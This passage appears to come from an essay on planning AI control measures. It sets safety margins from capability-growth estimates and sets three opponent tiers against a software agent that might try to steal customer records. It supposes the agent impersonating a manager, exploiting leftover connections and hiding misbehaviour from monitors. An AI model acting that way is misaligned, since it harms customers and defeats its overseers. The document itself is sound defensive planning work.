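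The second case is worse for a planner who sets the opponent's strength by measuring current models. Karnofsky compares testing today's models to studying medicine only on mice, because today's models may lack the abilities that would make a later system dangerous. He also admits that his Magma story, in which the world has barely changed but transformative AI is a year away, implies a faster transition than he expects.

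So nearcasting is a good way to write the first draft of a plan. The draft needs an expiration date, which depends on how fast AI systems are improving.

### How long does a safety margin last?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure of how fast models are improving. If it doubles every four months, then after *t* months it will have grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4), which is 2 after four months, 2.8 after six and 8 after a year. A plan that must last a year without revision needs to hold against an opponent eight times as capable, on this measure, as the strongest one today. If the company reviews the plan after four months, the plan only needs to hold against an opponent twice as capable until then.

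The four-month figure is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives different doubling times depending on the starting year. AISI estimated 4.2 months in May, using the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic said "roughly every four months" in June.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | How long a margin of eight lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 9 months |
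| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 13 months |
| AISI, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7 times | 13 months |
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 4 times | 19 months |

These estimates aren't independent, because AISI used METR's measure. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised the scores of recent models by up to a quarter, so the 89-day estimate should be slightly longer. A cautious planner might still use the fastest estimate, which would call for a margin of 17 to cover a year, or a review after nine months.

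The current frontier is even harder to estimate. METR's horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24 depending on how it scored cheating, which equals a year and a half of growth at one doubling every four months. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. A planner who had the growth rate exactly right could still be wrong by a year because of an error in the starting point.

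The time horizon doesn't measure the ability to find loopholes either, and nobody has shown that a horizon eight times as long is equivalent to eight times as many random draws. In the earlier calculation, going from 100,000 draws to 800,000 would raise the opponent's chance of finding the one harmful action among a million from about 10% to 55%. The factor of eight is best treated as a convention that reminds planners the opponent will improve.

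Capability also increases in steps, because companies release new models every few months. A plan that reviewers approved on Monday may face a much stronger agent on Tuesday. The company should review the plan before it switches to a new model, even if the regular review isn't due. It should also allow for the time that reviews and repairs take. If each takes a month, a plan that the company reviews every four months has to last six, so its margin should be 2.8.

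The three years between mock attacks on a nuclear plant would be far too long to wait between tests against an AI opponent. If the AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time.

### Three tiers for the software agent

The company with the software agent doesn't have to choose a single opponent. It can plan against three and ask something different of each.

The lowest tier is ordinary error, in which nothing is searching for a way to do harm. The agent misunderstands a fault report, or a tired engineer approves a bad change. The company can treat these errors as random and count them. If the agent makes 2,000 changes a month, one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and the engineers catch 90% of those, a bad change reaches customers about once every five months. The company can decide whether that rate is acceptable and make sure it can reverse a change quickly.

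In the middle tier, the company assumes that its agent wants the customer records and is somewhat more capable than the strongest measured model. It hires testers to build a copy of its systems with invented records and has that model try to steal them. The company has no future model to test with, so it gives the testers advantages, such as the source code, a stolen password and eight times as many attempts. These are rough substitutes for greater ability, because eight ordinary attempts may all miss a route that one very clever attempt would find.

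Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. The company can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. This sounds reassuring, but an agent that could keep trying at a 1% success rate would eventually get in. The company also needs alarms that stop the agent after a failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and the alarm catches a failed one with probability *c*, the chance that the agent succeeds before the alarm stops it is

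*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*).

| Success rate per attempt | Alarm catches half of failures | Alarm catches 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 8% | 14.8% | 8.8% |

Even a poor alarm greatly reduces the risk compared with allowing unlimited attempts. But if the next model succeeds eight times as often, better alarms can't bring the risk below 8%. The company then has to make each attempt less likely to succeed, for example by removing access the agent doesn't need.

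The top tier is an unlimited opponent. The engineers spend a day or two asking how it would get the records, and write down every assumption they rely on to stop it. They don't try to defeat it or estimate how likely it is.

| Assumption | How it could be false | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's computer has no route to the records | Someone left an old connection open | Checks every month |
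| The only copy is in the database | An engineer's laptop holds another | Searches for copies and deletes them |
| Staff who can read the records ignore requests from the agent | The agent sends a message in a manager's name | Requires staff to confirm requests by phone |
| The cloud provider keeps its customers' data separate | The processor has an unknown flaw | Accepts the risk and prepares to notify customers |

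An unlimited opponent gets through if even one of these is false. The company can address most of them cheaply. It can't check the last one, so it decides who will deal with the consequences, as the nuclear industry does for attacks by enemy states. No single company could deal with large enough consequences. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone, and calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules could assign responsibility for the attackers that developers leave out of their plans, as American nuclear law does.

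### When should the company change its assumptions?

The company should decide in advance what would change each tier, or it will end up with the ever-growing list of safeguards that Herley warned about.

| Tier | Raise it when | Lower it when |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Errors exceed the agreed rate, or the agent gets new duties | Errors stay below the rate for a set number of changes |
| Frontier plus margin | A stronger model appears, the agent gets more access, testers succeed, or monitors catch an attempt | The agent loses access, or independent tests show that a safeguard makes no difference |
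| Unlimited opponent, for listing assumptions | A mistake would be harder to reverse, or an incident exposes an assumption nobody had listed | The exercise stops producing assumptions worth checking |

The assumed opponent's strength varies in the middle tier, but in the top tier it is always unlimited, and the company changes only how much time it spends on the exercise.

A fall in the number of incidents isn't on its own a reason to lower the middle tier. In Karnofsky's story about a careless AI industry, an executive shows a colleague a chart of incidents dropping as the models get more powerful, and extends the line to zero. The colleague answers that the models may be getting better at avoiding detection. A company can better tell whether models are misbehaving less or hiding it better if it regularly plants harmful changes and checks that its monitors still catch them. If the monitors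 catch nearly all the planted changes and nothing else, that is some evidence that the models aren't making harmful changes, at least ones like those planted.

Existing proposals give much clearer rules for assuming a stronger opponent than for assuming a weaker one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, and DeepMind's framework similarly ties stronger security to particular abilities. In thezvi's summary of the safety-case guidelines, the response escalates as incidents get more severe, but the summary gives no condition for relaxing it. OpenAI's December proposal allows limits to loosen as confidence in safety methods grows, but outsiders couldn't verify the measure of that confidence.

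Others have no rule for when to assume a stronger or weaker opponent. RAND describes what each security level should stop, but leaves developers to decide when they need the next one. Nearcasting doesn't specify what changes in the world or in AI systems would make a nearcast out of date. Someone who always plans for an unlimited opponent can't have such a rule. Lacking one does little harm in a two-day search for assumptions, but it is a serious fault in a plan used to set a company's annual spending.
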